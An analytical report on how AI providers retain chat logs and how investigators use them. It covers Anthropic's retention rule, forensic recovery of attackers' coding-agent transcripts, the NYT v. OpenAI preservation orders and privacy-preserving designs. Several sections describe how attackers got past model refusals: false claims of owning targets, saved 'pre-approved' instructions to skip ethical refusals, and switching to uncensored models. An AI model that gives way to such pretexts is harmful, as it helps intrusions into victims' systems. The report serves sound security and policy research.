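Anthropic also wrote that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of defensive value in their chats, and that early insight into their work could help governments. That may well be true of a weapons laboratory, but a scientist who accepts that a provider checks for abuse hasn't necessarily agreed to become a source of intelligence. A company that finds stored chats useful for this purpose also has a reason to keep more of them.

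### The dispute over zero data retention

Hospitals, law firms and banks that want zero retention may have to follow rules on who can see a client's legal documents or a drug company's safety reports, and a provider's approved reviewers are still outsiders. According to Anthropic, businesses also found it a lot of work to add another company that stores their data, since they have to notify their customers and update contracts. Zero retention also improves security, because it leaves no stored prompts to steal.

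The argument for retention is that one exchange often reveals too little. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Retention can also protect the customer. Anthropic said that theft of a business's credentials is hard to detect without monitoring its traffic for abnormal behaviour.

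In biology, Anthropic called data retention one of the "necessary ingredients" of safe access, along with account and institutional signals that verify who the users are. The orthopoxvirus and toxin cases support this. Classifiers let most of that work through, so Anthropic could recognise the work as concerning only because it had access to the content.

The chikungunya case gives more qualified support. With 30 days of the platform's traffic, Anthropic could have found out what the other researchers were doing. The records might not have kept the operator out, since the operator came back with new identities after Anthropic already knew about the platform.

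Anthropic's retention rule would also have missed all five cases, because it applies only to the most capable models and the researchers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The rule doesn't cover Opus 5, which drafted the grant in an hour, so an approved customer can still use it with zero retention. Anthropic can reply that its stronger models pose a greater risk. But if the biology cases are the reason for retention, a rule based on the type of research would fit them better than one based on the model.

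### Which models require retention

By late November 2026, Anthropic had applied the rule to six models. The table lists Anthropic's terms for those models and OpenAI's terms for its API.

| Models | Normal retention | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days | No exception announced |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days | Temporarily, for eligible customers' internal business applications |
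| Other Claude models | Set by the customer's existing agreement | By approval |
| OpenAI models through the API | Up to 30 days | By approval, but OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers |

The Claude rule also applies when customers use the models through another company's cloud. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a request on Amazon's Bedrock service fails with an error if the customer's settings don't allow the data retention that the model requires.

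Customers objected to the retention rule at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and a day later Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) cited a report by The Verge that Microsoft was restricting its staff's use of the model because of the rule. The research firm Forrester warned businesses in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had negotiated.

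In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that customers would dislike it and that it could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero retention on its frontier models.

By early September, Anthropic had offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until its own alternative was ready. The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Thirty-day retention remains the default, and the exception doesn't mention Mythos. Competition probably had more to do with the change than any new safety evidence, because Anthropic published the biology cases, with an argument for retention, about a week later.

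### Designs between keeping everything and keeping nothing

To compare the alternatives, suppose 40 researchers on a platform each send 500 requests in 30 days. One of them is working on a worrying project, and a classifier flags ten of that person's requests and nobody else's.

| Design | Requests saved from the worrying project | Requests saved from other researchers | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
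| Zero retention without exceptions | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| Flagged content only | 10 | 0 | The provider's reviewers |
| 30 days for everyone | 500 | 19,500 | The provider's approved reviewers |
| Customer-held logs covering 30 days | 500 | 19,500 | The customer, and anyone it chooses to share them with |

Keeping only flagged content is by far the best for privacy of the three designs that save anything. Ten requests may be enough to justify a ban, but they may not show whether the project is dangerous or how much the model helped. This design also saves nothing if the classifier flags nothing, which could easily happen with work like the orthopoxvirus application.

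Thirty-day retention stores the whole project, but also 39 other people's work. Restricting who can read the records, as Anthropic does, reduces the intrusion, but reviewers could still read the other researchers' work if a classifier flags it too or the provider searches by institution.

Some large businesses have come to support customer-held logs. Anthropic developed its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. One bank said its logs would stay in "a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, but they do address customers' earlier objection about who would hold the data.

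The design depends on the customer being honest. Anthropic's alerts go directly to the customer, so a platform built to evade Anthropic's rules would learn how it had been detected. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI itself receives limited alerts, which may be enough to act against an account even if the customer withholds the content.

It also matters which customer holds the logs. The chikungunya platform reached Claude through partners, and a partner that kept records could have shared them even if the platform refused. Anthropic now lets some products built on Claude offer zero retention on Fable to their own eligible business customers. The terms need to ensure that someone checks who those customers are, or another platform could similarly conceal its use of Claude by going through an honest company.

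When OpenAI withdraws zero retention from a customer, it can use Private Retention instead. It stores the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, so the customer can't quietly delete the evidence. The content is excluded from human review unless the law requires otherwise. If the customer holds the encryption keys, as OpenAI proposed in August, investigators would still need the customer's help to read the logs.

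Verifying users in advance would reduce the need for this investigative work. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to models with advanced biological abilities, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from the toxin cases. An investigator would start with a real name and institution, which would remove much of the work of linking accounts.

But the scientists in these cases were working researchers, some at real institutes that could have vouched for them. A trusted-access programme would probably have rejected them because of their country or employer, along with colleagues doing ordinary civilian science. It would also have to watch for approved researchers passing on requests for people it had rejected, which would require the provider to keep at least some records of what its trusted users ask.

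## Prompt logs recovered from attackers' own computers

Zero data retention erases the provider's copy of a conversation, but another copy may remain on the customer's computer. Coding agents save their sessions there so that users can resume work later. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores these transcripts as plain text and keeps them for 30 days by default. Anyone with access to the computer can read them without asking the provider. In 2026, several security firms read such transcripts after hackers left their files exposed.

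### The Cisco Talos study

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of logs from attackers' computers running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, a code editor with AI agents. Nick Biasini, a technical leader at Talos, said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

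Cisco Talos called its collection "significant" but did not publish how many computers, people or sessions it covered, or explain how it chose the ten or so cases it described. It gave session counts for only three of those cases (5, 64 and 2). The researchers read the prompts alongside any code, settings and server records they had recovered, and judged people's skill from signs such as their questions and coding mistakes.

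| Operator | Recovered material | What it established | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android TVs | Conversation with a model | The model wrote software for flooding websites with traffic, then began to object | The contents of some text files that the conversation mentions |
| Bulk emailer | 5 sessions | The model built and ran a platform for testing millions of old addresses | Whether the operator sent a later campaign that the model drafted |
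| French-speaking password thief | Instructions, tools and output, but no conversation | The operator listed 9,180 targets and collected data from 54 | What the operator asked the model, beyond the saved instructions |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Conversations and mining records | Up to 582 hacked machines were mining at once | Whether AI helped to create the mining software |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | 64 sessions | The model's program tried about 1.9 million passwords without success | Whether anyone had authorised the work |

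The study's main finding is that AI helped skilled attackers much more than novices. The novice with the Android TVs got a working tool but did not understand it, so each repair meant again having to persuade a model that was increasingly likely to refuse. The bulk emailer knew a lot about email delivery but little about programming, and the model spent much of its time fixing its own earlier mistakes. At the other extreme, a group built Hephaestus, a system of more than a dozen specialised agents that could break into a network and stay there without human help. It succeeded several times, mainly in Southeast Asia.

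This pattern is believable, but the cases can't show how much of the difference came from AI. Skilled attackers probably had better tools and more ambitious goals to begin with. The sample also contains only people who left their files exposed, so its "advanced" users were good at hacking but careless with their own servers. More careful attackers may use AI differently.

Cisco Talos also wrote that attackers' use of AI is "exploding", but its collection can't establish this because it has no total or comparison period. Its finding that safeguards gave little protection is better supported, since people often got past a refusal by claiming that they owned the target. However, the sample may exaggerate how easily models comply, because people who give up after a few refusals are unlikely to build the servers full of hacking tools that researchers find.

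Some of the people in the collection may not have been criminals. One had files listing which systems a company had authorised outsiders to test, which were off limits, and how much it paid for each type of flaw. The researchers thought this person was probably legitimate. Without those files, the same prompts could have looked like preparation for an attack.

### What the provider may not have

A local log can cover the use of models from several providers. One Spanish-speaking attacker asked a model to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, and the model resisted. The attacker switched to an uncensored model, which complied, and the agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users. The first model's provider would have a record of the resistance but not of what followed.

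The computer may also contain files that the agent never sent to a model. The French-speaking thief's files included a list of 121 commands the agent could run without asking permission, and a progress marker at line 18,222,511 of a target list.

Saved instructions can also show planning. A Russian-speaking fraudster had saved a claim that every target was "pre-approved" and an instruction to skip ethical refusals. These are better evidence of a deliberate attempt to get around safeguards than a single misleading prompt.

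By default, Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days. Anthropic normally keeps its own copy for the same period, unless a consumer allows training, so the local copy may not last longer. But users can change the local setting, and dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* reports that the program deletes old transcripts when it starts. A computer that nobody has used since the attack may therefore still have transcripts that the provider deleted months ago. Investigators should copy the disk before opening Claude Code, because starting it could erase them.

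### A stolen copy of Claude

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware researchers OALABS, shows how misleading an account's registered owner can be. An attacker installed Claude Code and Codex on someone else's server and used them to break into companies. The server's owner copied the attacker's working folder and gave it to the researchers. It contained more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that the logs did not confirm that the attacker had made any money.

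When OALABS put the sessions in chronological order, it found that the Claude installation had belonged to a software developer. Somebody broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation to another server two weeks later. The logs contained work by both people. If the attacker was still using the developer's login, Anthropic's account records would have pointed to the developer.

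The sessions contained better clues to the attacker's identity. According to Help Net Security, he asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home IP address while checking whether someone had hacked one of his machines. The researchers concluded from this and other evidence that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa.

As with a stolen API key, this conclusion depends on correctly telling two people's sessions apart. The developer might also have edited a résumé or investigated a hacked server.

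An agent's commands can confuse investigators even when the computer hasn't been stolen. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a developer who used Codex to deal with malicious activity on a Linux machine. Codex did not fully remove the threat, and its commands made it harder for the security team to work out what the intruder had done.

### Tests of what programs leave behind

Researchers have also run chat and agent programs on test machines to find out which traces survive. For *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues acted as suspects, for instance by asking for a phishing email, then deleted the app. They captured the computer's memory with Magnet RAM Capture, copied its disk with FTK Imager and searched the copy with Autopsy.

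Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested three programs that run models on the user's own computer, so no provider keeps a log. He gave each program ten scripted prompts on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down normally and searched the disks. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that the Spanish-speaking attacker had also used. They copied the disk after each action and used The Sleuth Kit, a set of forensic tools, to find what had changed.

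| Program | Recovered | Missing or short-lived |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Windows | Text of the phishing email, from memory, after the app's deletion; traces of the app in Windows' settings database | The contents of memory, once the computer shuts down |
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and replies, with times | Nothing from the scripted chats |
| Ollama | All ten prompts typed at the command line | Replies, and prompts sent by other programs, which its history file omits |
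| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started the program | Every prompt typed after it had started, unless investigators captured the memory |
| OpenClaw | Messages, tool calls, results and some reasoning | The full text the model received; runtime logs older than 24 hours |

Investigators will usually recover less in real cases. The researchers knew what they had typed, and they did not test ChatGPT or the local programs on encrypted disks. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues also examined complete chats, but they got these from ChatGPT's export feature, which requires access to the account and copies the provider's record.

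Deleting a conversation doesn't always erase it. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw only renames a deleted transcript and drops it from the session list, so an investigator who relied on the list would miss the transcript.

Their study also shows how a complete transcript can mislead. When OpenClaw's main agent gives a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user", so someone who read only that file could blame a person for an instruction that came from the main agent. The same request can also leave different traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties, so the lack of a scheduled task doesn't prove that the user never asked for a reminder.

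### Comparing the two records

Until it expires, the provider's record can expose edited or deleted transcripts and the use of a second machine.

| Result of the comparison | Possible explanations | How to narrow them down |
|---|---|---|
| Both records contain the same exchange | The local copy is accurate, at least for this exchange | Use the victim's logs to find out what happened next |
| Only the provider has it | The user deleted it, used another computer or shared the account | Compare network addresses and look for gaps in the local list of sessions |
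| Only the computer has it | The provider's copy expired, the request went through another account or provider, or somebody invented it | Check the model name, API key and billing records |
| The wording differs | Somebody edited the local copy, or the program saved a shortened version | See whether the program shortens other exchanges in the same way |

Investigators can do some of these checks with local files alone. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a toolkit for finding agents' files, collects session lists with names, times and message volumes. A listed session with no transcript may have been deleted. Gruber and Hilgert write that in OpenClaw, a tool call in the runtime log that is missing from the transcript suggests tampering. Investigators have only a day or so to save that log.

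Billing data can help show whether recovered transcripts are complete, even when the provider has deleted all the text. OpenClaw's transcripts record how many tokens each reply used. Suppose the transcripts on a suspect's laptop add up to 40 million tokens for one API key in March, but the provider charged that key for 100 million. The other 60 million must have come from somewhere else, such as deleted sessions, a second computer or another person with the key. If the totals matched, large sessions would probably not be missing, but somebody could still have changed the wording of the transcripts.

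A model provider's records become more important when the attacker's computer is no longer available. CloudSEK, a security firm, copied 142,262 files from an attacker's exposed server, which later went offline. Nobody can now compare CloudSEK's copy with the original, but a model provider could still confirm individual exchanges if it has kept them.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

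Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude against the Mexican government. Check Point, another security company, writes in its summary of Gambit's findings that one operator broke into nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and that researchers learned of it only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled.

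The hacker presented the work as an authorised search for security flaws. Claims Journal (2026) quotes a transcript in which Claude objected to instructions to delete logs and hide command history, pointing out that an honest tester has to document the work. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan. If the hacker did delete the agencies' logs, the transcripts on the hacker's servers may be the best surviving record of some intrusions.

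Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. This supports Gambit's claim that the attacker used Claude, but not Gambit's figures for the damage. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Gambit did. If Anthropic kept unflagged sessions for 30 days and began preserving records only when Gambit published on 25 February, it would have lost unflagged sessions from before 26 January, which covers roughly the first month of the campaign. An earlier warning from Gambit would have let Anthropic save more, and Claude's objections may have led Anthropic's systems to flag some sessions.

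OpenAI's version of events is harder to reconcile with Gambit's. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused. But Gambit's full report, published in April, described extensive use of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well as Claude Code, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. They could both be right if OpenAI was describing one account and the hacker had another. If the recovered files include an API key or request identifier, OpenAI could look it up, which could settle the question.

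Two of the supposed victims, Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute, dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. The same article puts the number of stolen taxpayer records at nearly 195 million. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total must include companies, people who have died, or several records for the same person. The agencies could test the claim by comparing a sample of the recovered records with their own databases.

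A second firm, Oasis Security, examined the attacker's files and also found AI conversations and stolen data. Its report, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), likewise concluded that the attacker had used Claude extensively. This makes it less likely that Gambit misread the evidence. But if both firms worked from copies of the same server, their agreement can't rule out that the attacker had altered the files before either firm found them.

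## New York Times v. OpenAI and the privacy cost of keeping chats

Anthropic may have lost the first month of records in the Mexican case because its ordinary deletion schedule kept running. In a copyright dispute between the New York Times and OpenAI, a court stopped OpenAI's deletion schedule. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and it wanted chats as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles. Unlike a misuse investigator, the Times had no suspect or accounts to link, and it did not need to know who any user was.

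### The preservation order

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The Times and other news publishers argued that this destroyed evidence, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the chat. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything. She changed her mind after the publishers wrote that the volume of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

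In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025), then OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans and API customers with zero data retention. Individuals and small businesses therefore lost the control over deletion that large organisations kept.

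In its June objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that it already held tens of billions of chats, enough for a statistical sample. It added that the publishers had no evidence of people deleting chats to cover their tracks, and that API customers couldn't choose individual logs to delete. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

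The inference is plausible, but neither side had measured it. Wang had asked for a way to test whether chats marked for deletion differed from the rest. Misuse investigators would benefit from the same test. If offenders delete their chats more often than other people do, the 30-day rule destroys a larger share of the useful evidence than of all chats.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Lightcap wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data, which dated from April to September. The data presumably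 starts in April because OpenAI erased chats 30 days after deletion, so a chat deleted in mid-April would have been due for erasure in mid-May, when the duty began.

The agreement also contained a much narrower hold. OpenAI searched for accounts associated with about 90 websites that the publishers listed, most of them obscure news sites, and agreed to keep preserving those accounts' chats. This is closer to what a misuse investigator needs, because it covers only accounts chosen for a reason, and everyone else can still delete theirs.

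### Twenty million chats

The publishers also wanted chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally settled for 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that these were consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample therefore contained nothing that users wrote while the preservation order was in force. The order could have affected the sample only by preserving older chats that users deleted that summer.

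In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after de-identifying it, which meant using software to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers. In December she extended the order to the authors who were also suing. OpenAI (2025), in a filing that month, proposed instead to search the sample for strings of words from the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matching chats. Classifiers would sort the rest by type of use, and nobody outside OpenAI would read them.

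The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were directly relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. But OpenAI's defence relied partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news. The other chats are evidence about that claim, so Wang had reason to treat them as relevant too.

A smaller disclosure could probably have served both purposes. If 10% of chats concern news, a random sample of about 3,500 is enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The publishers could therefore have checked OpenAI's classifiers by reading a few thousand chats. They would have needed the full 20 million only to find rare copies of articles, and software can do that search without anyone reading the chats that don't match. But the publishers would still have had to trust OpenAI to run the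 search properly, and by then they no longer trusted it.

Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The National Law Review reports that he relied on three safeguards, which were the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order governing the material. He also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, though a person who types a medical question into a chatbot has not chosen to share it with a newspaper's lawyers.

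OpenAI had argued in its December filing that de-identification was not designed to remove private details that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical facts, source code or a trading strategy. It had also noted that the Times had so far successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chats, which contained the same sort of material. Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy* reports that a Times spokesperson, responding to an OpenAI blog post about the dispute, had said no ChatGPT user's privacy was at risk. That claim goes too far, since a protective order restricts what lawyers and experts may do with a chat but doesn't stop them from reading it.

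Keeping chats weakens OpenAI's position, since it could hand over chats from 2022 only because it still had them. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data.

### The 2026 disputes over the logs

In January the publishers, dissatisfied with what they had received, asked the court to hold OpenAI in contempt. Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big City Brawl Over OpenAI's Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026) reports their claims that OpenAI had let millions of logs be deleted and had replaced at least a million of the requested chats with different ones. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports that they also alleged OpenAI had made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them on 24 occasions.

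OpenAI had already said that compression was an ordinary way to store a huge volume of data. Once a chat is compressed, staff can search only a few details, such as its date. To find every mention of the New York Times, they would have to decompress billions of chats.

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chat logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that she put off a decision on penalties. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these chats as "recently discovered". The two orders together cover 108 million chats.

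The publishers asked for sanctions again in July, after questioning an OpenAI employee under oath. Their lawyers said the testimony showed that OpenAI had misled the court for two years about its ability to search its logs, according to *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people. In early November the parties were still waiting to hear whether Stein would decide the copyright claims without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

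Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a provider can keep chats, with all the loss of privacy that entails, without giving investigators a usable record. Redaction can also make a record unusable. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* relays a complaint that OpenAI's billions of redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and reporters, which were the words the publishers most needed to search for. In a hacking case, software that automatically removed names and numbers might delete the victim's name and the address of the attacked server.

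### Six times as much data

Suppose a provider has 100 million users who each send ten messages a day. Extending retention from 30 to 180 days would increase the messages it holds from 300 to 1,800 per user, and from 30 billion to 180 billion in total. That is about a sixfold increase, although recent users would not yet have six months of messages to keep.

This total doesn't depend on how many investigations the provider carries out. If it carries out 5,000 a year and each involves ten accounts, it investigates 50,000 accounts, or one user in 2,000. It stores six times as much writing from the other 99.95% of users for cases that don't involve them. The extra records help only when some of the misuse took place between 30 and 180 days before anyone started preserving evidence. Those cases probably include many of the most serious ones, but a provider that wants longer retention should publish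 how many of its investigations failed because records had expired.

This calculation applies to API logs and other data with a fixed retention period. ChatGPT and Claude keep ordinary consumer chats until the user deletes them, so a longer retention period would mainly affect deleted and temporary chats, which are the chats people have most clearly asked not to have kept.

### Other people's lawsuits and prosecutions

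Once a provider has stored a chat, people can request it for reasons unrelated to AI misuse. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), the Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The actual number is probably higher, because much of the evidence lawyers and police collect never becomes public.

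A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. A lawyer at the firm representing him said the messages did not affect the outcome, but the companies' lawyers had still read them. In another case, a financial executive under criminal investigation had asked Claude about possible defence strategies. The judge refused to treat the chats as confidential legal advice because Claude is not a lawyer, according to the Post's account of the ruling, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

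Shorter retention by providers would prevent only some of this. Police often find chats by looking through a suspect's phone, and a defence lawyers' group told the Post that most people consent to such searches. The provider's copy matters most after a user has deleted the chat from the app. Under the 2025 preservation order, OpenAI kept copies of millions of chats that users had deleted, though it wrote that October that it was not turning them over to anyone "at this time".

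### Reading by staff and contractors

A stored chat can also reach people inside the provider or at firms it hires. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The plaintiffs' claim, including the figure, is not a finding.

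The provider could give better evidence by reporting how many chats people read each month, why they read them and where they work. If this reading happens within days of the chat, a shorter retention period would not prevent most of it, but it would stop someone from going back to an old chat after a new suspicion, a change of policy or out of curiosity.

### Breaches

Chat records have already leaked. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chat histories. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported the problem.

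A longer retention period makes a breach worse, because a thief who copies the whole store gets 180 days of messages instead of 30. A larger store plausibly also attracts more thieves, which would make a breach more likely, but this is conjecture.

### Government demands

OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) reported that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week that November. The disclosures therefore affected roughly one user in ten million, which makes the direct risk to an average user tiny.

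The figure excludes chats that police found on phones. It also excludes people OpenAI reported on its own initiative, a number the company declined to give the Post. One of these reports led to the conviction of a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. That case depended on OpenAI noticing the chats, and nothing in the published account suggests that longer retention would have helped. The average user's risk is also a poor guide for dissidents and journalists' sources, who have much more to fear from a government demand. The rapid growth in disclosures matters more to them than the current total.

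### Re-identification

Removing names doesn't reliably make a chat anonymous. OpenAI's December filing cites the best-known example. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users with code numbers in place of names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. This case shows that identification was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

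*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could match pseudonymous online writing to other profiles of the same people. In the best result, the models found 68% of the true matches, and nine out of ten matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. The test required something to match against, so a person who has never written publicly would be harder to find. But a chat often includes a job, a town and an illness, and language models can now read millions of chats without a team of reporters.

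### False accusations

Nobody has published a rate of false accusations from stored chats, so their number is conjecture, but the example with 100 million users shows how they could arise. Suppose a search for suspicious text wrongly picks out one message in a billion. It would return about 30 innocent messages from the 30-day store and about 180 from the 180-day store. To get no more false leads than before, the provider would have to cut the search's false-positive rate to one-sixth.

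Old chats are also harder to explain. In one message the Post found in court records, a user asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email deleted a year earlier. A person destroying evidence might ask that, but so might someone who had lost a receipt. After six months, the user may not remember why they asked. Longer records can also protect an innocent person, for example by showing that the question about the email followed an hour of work on a tax return. They help more if that person can access them too.

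### Holding back

OpenAI told the court that people feel freer to use ChatGPT when they control which chats it keeps. It cited an employee's declaration and complaints from the public, but offered no measurement of what people had stopped asking. The best evidence comes from other services. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Those readers were reacting to very prominent news about a government. We don't know whether chatbot users would react similarly if a company changed its terms to keep chats for 180 days instead of 30, especially since many of them never read the terms.

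Some users may not hold back enough to protect themselves. Mike Morgan, one of the teenager's lawyers, said that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, without realising that the other side in a lawsuit could read them. If that is common, longer retention mainly affects people who don't change their behaviour.

### Designs that lower the cost

A provider can reduce these costs without deleting everything, but most of the available designs give up something that an investigator might need.

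| Design | Questions it can still answer | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis | What kinds of misuse occur, and on what scale | Who did it, the exact words, and anything only one or two people do |
| Log metadata kept longer than content | When an account was active, and which accounts share a card, device or network | What the user asked and how much the model helped |
| Pseudonymous identifiers | What happened, when, and which sessions belong together | Who did it, until somebody approves re-linking |
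| Sealed storage with two keyholders | What, when, who and how much the model helped, once both agree to open it | Routine searches for accounts nobody suspects yet |
| Access logs and notice to users | Everything the underlying records can answer | Possibly other evidence, if notice comes too early and warns a suspect |

### Aggregate analysis

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's best-known tool for studying chats without reading them. A model first extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the summaries for remaining private details. Analysts see a map of subjects instead of individual chats. In a test on nearly 20,000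 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio can reveal misuse that looks harmless when each chat is read alone. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the similar prompts stood out as a group. To ban the accounts, staff still needed a way to identify them from the group. Clio would be much less useful against a lone attacker, because it protects the privacy of unusual users by hiding groups below a minimum size.

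Summaries can also leak private information. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked Clio's method by inserting chats written to be grouped with a target's chat. Knowing only the target's basic demographics and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from the summaries in 39% of tests on artificial data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a stronger defence in *Urania*, using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published result. This limit also prevents the result from exposing a single offender's conversation.

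OpenAI has done something similar for research. According to its December filing, it de-identified a million ChatGPT messages for a study of how people use the product, and nobody on the research team was allowed to read them. This approach is enough for a provider that wants to know whether phishing is increasing, but it doesn't help police investigate a particular phishing email. Once the chats have expired, nobody can go back to them to answer a new question.

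### Keeping log metadata longer than content

Wang used a version of this approach for OpenAI's API logs, telling the parties to rely on classifiers and "non-content information" instead of reading customers' requests. A provider could keep content for 30 days and metadata for 180. It could still link a newly discovered account to one abandoned four months earlier, and show when each was active.

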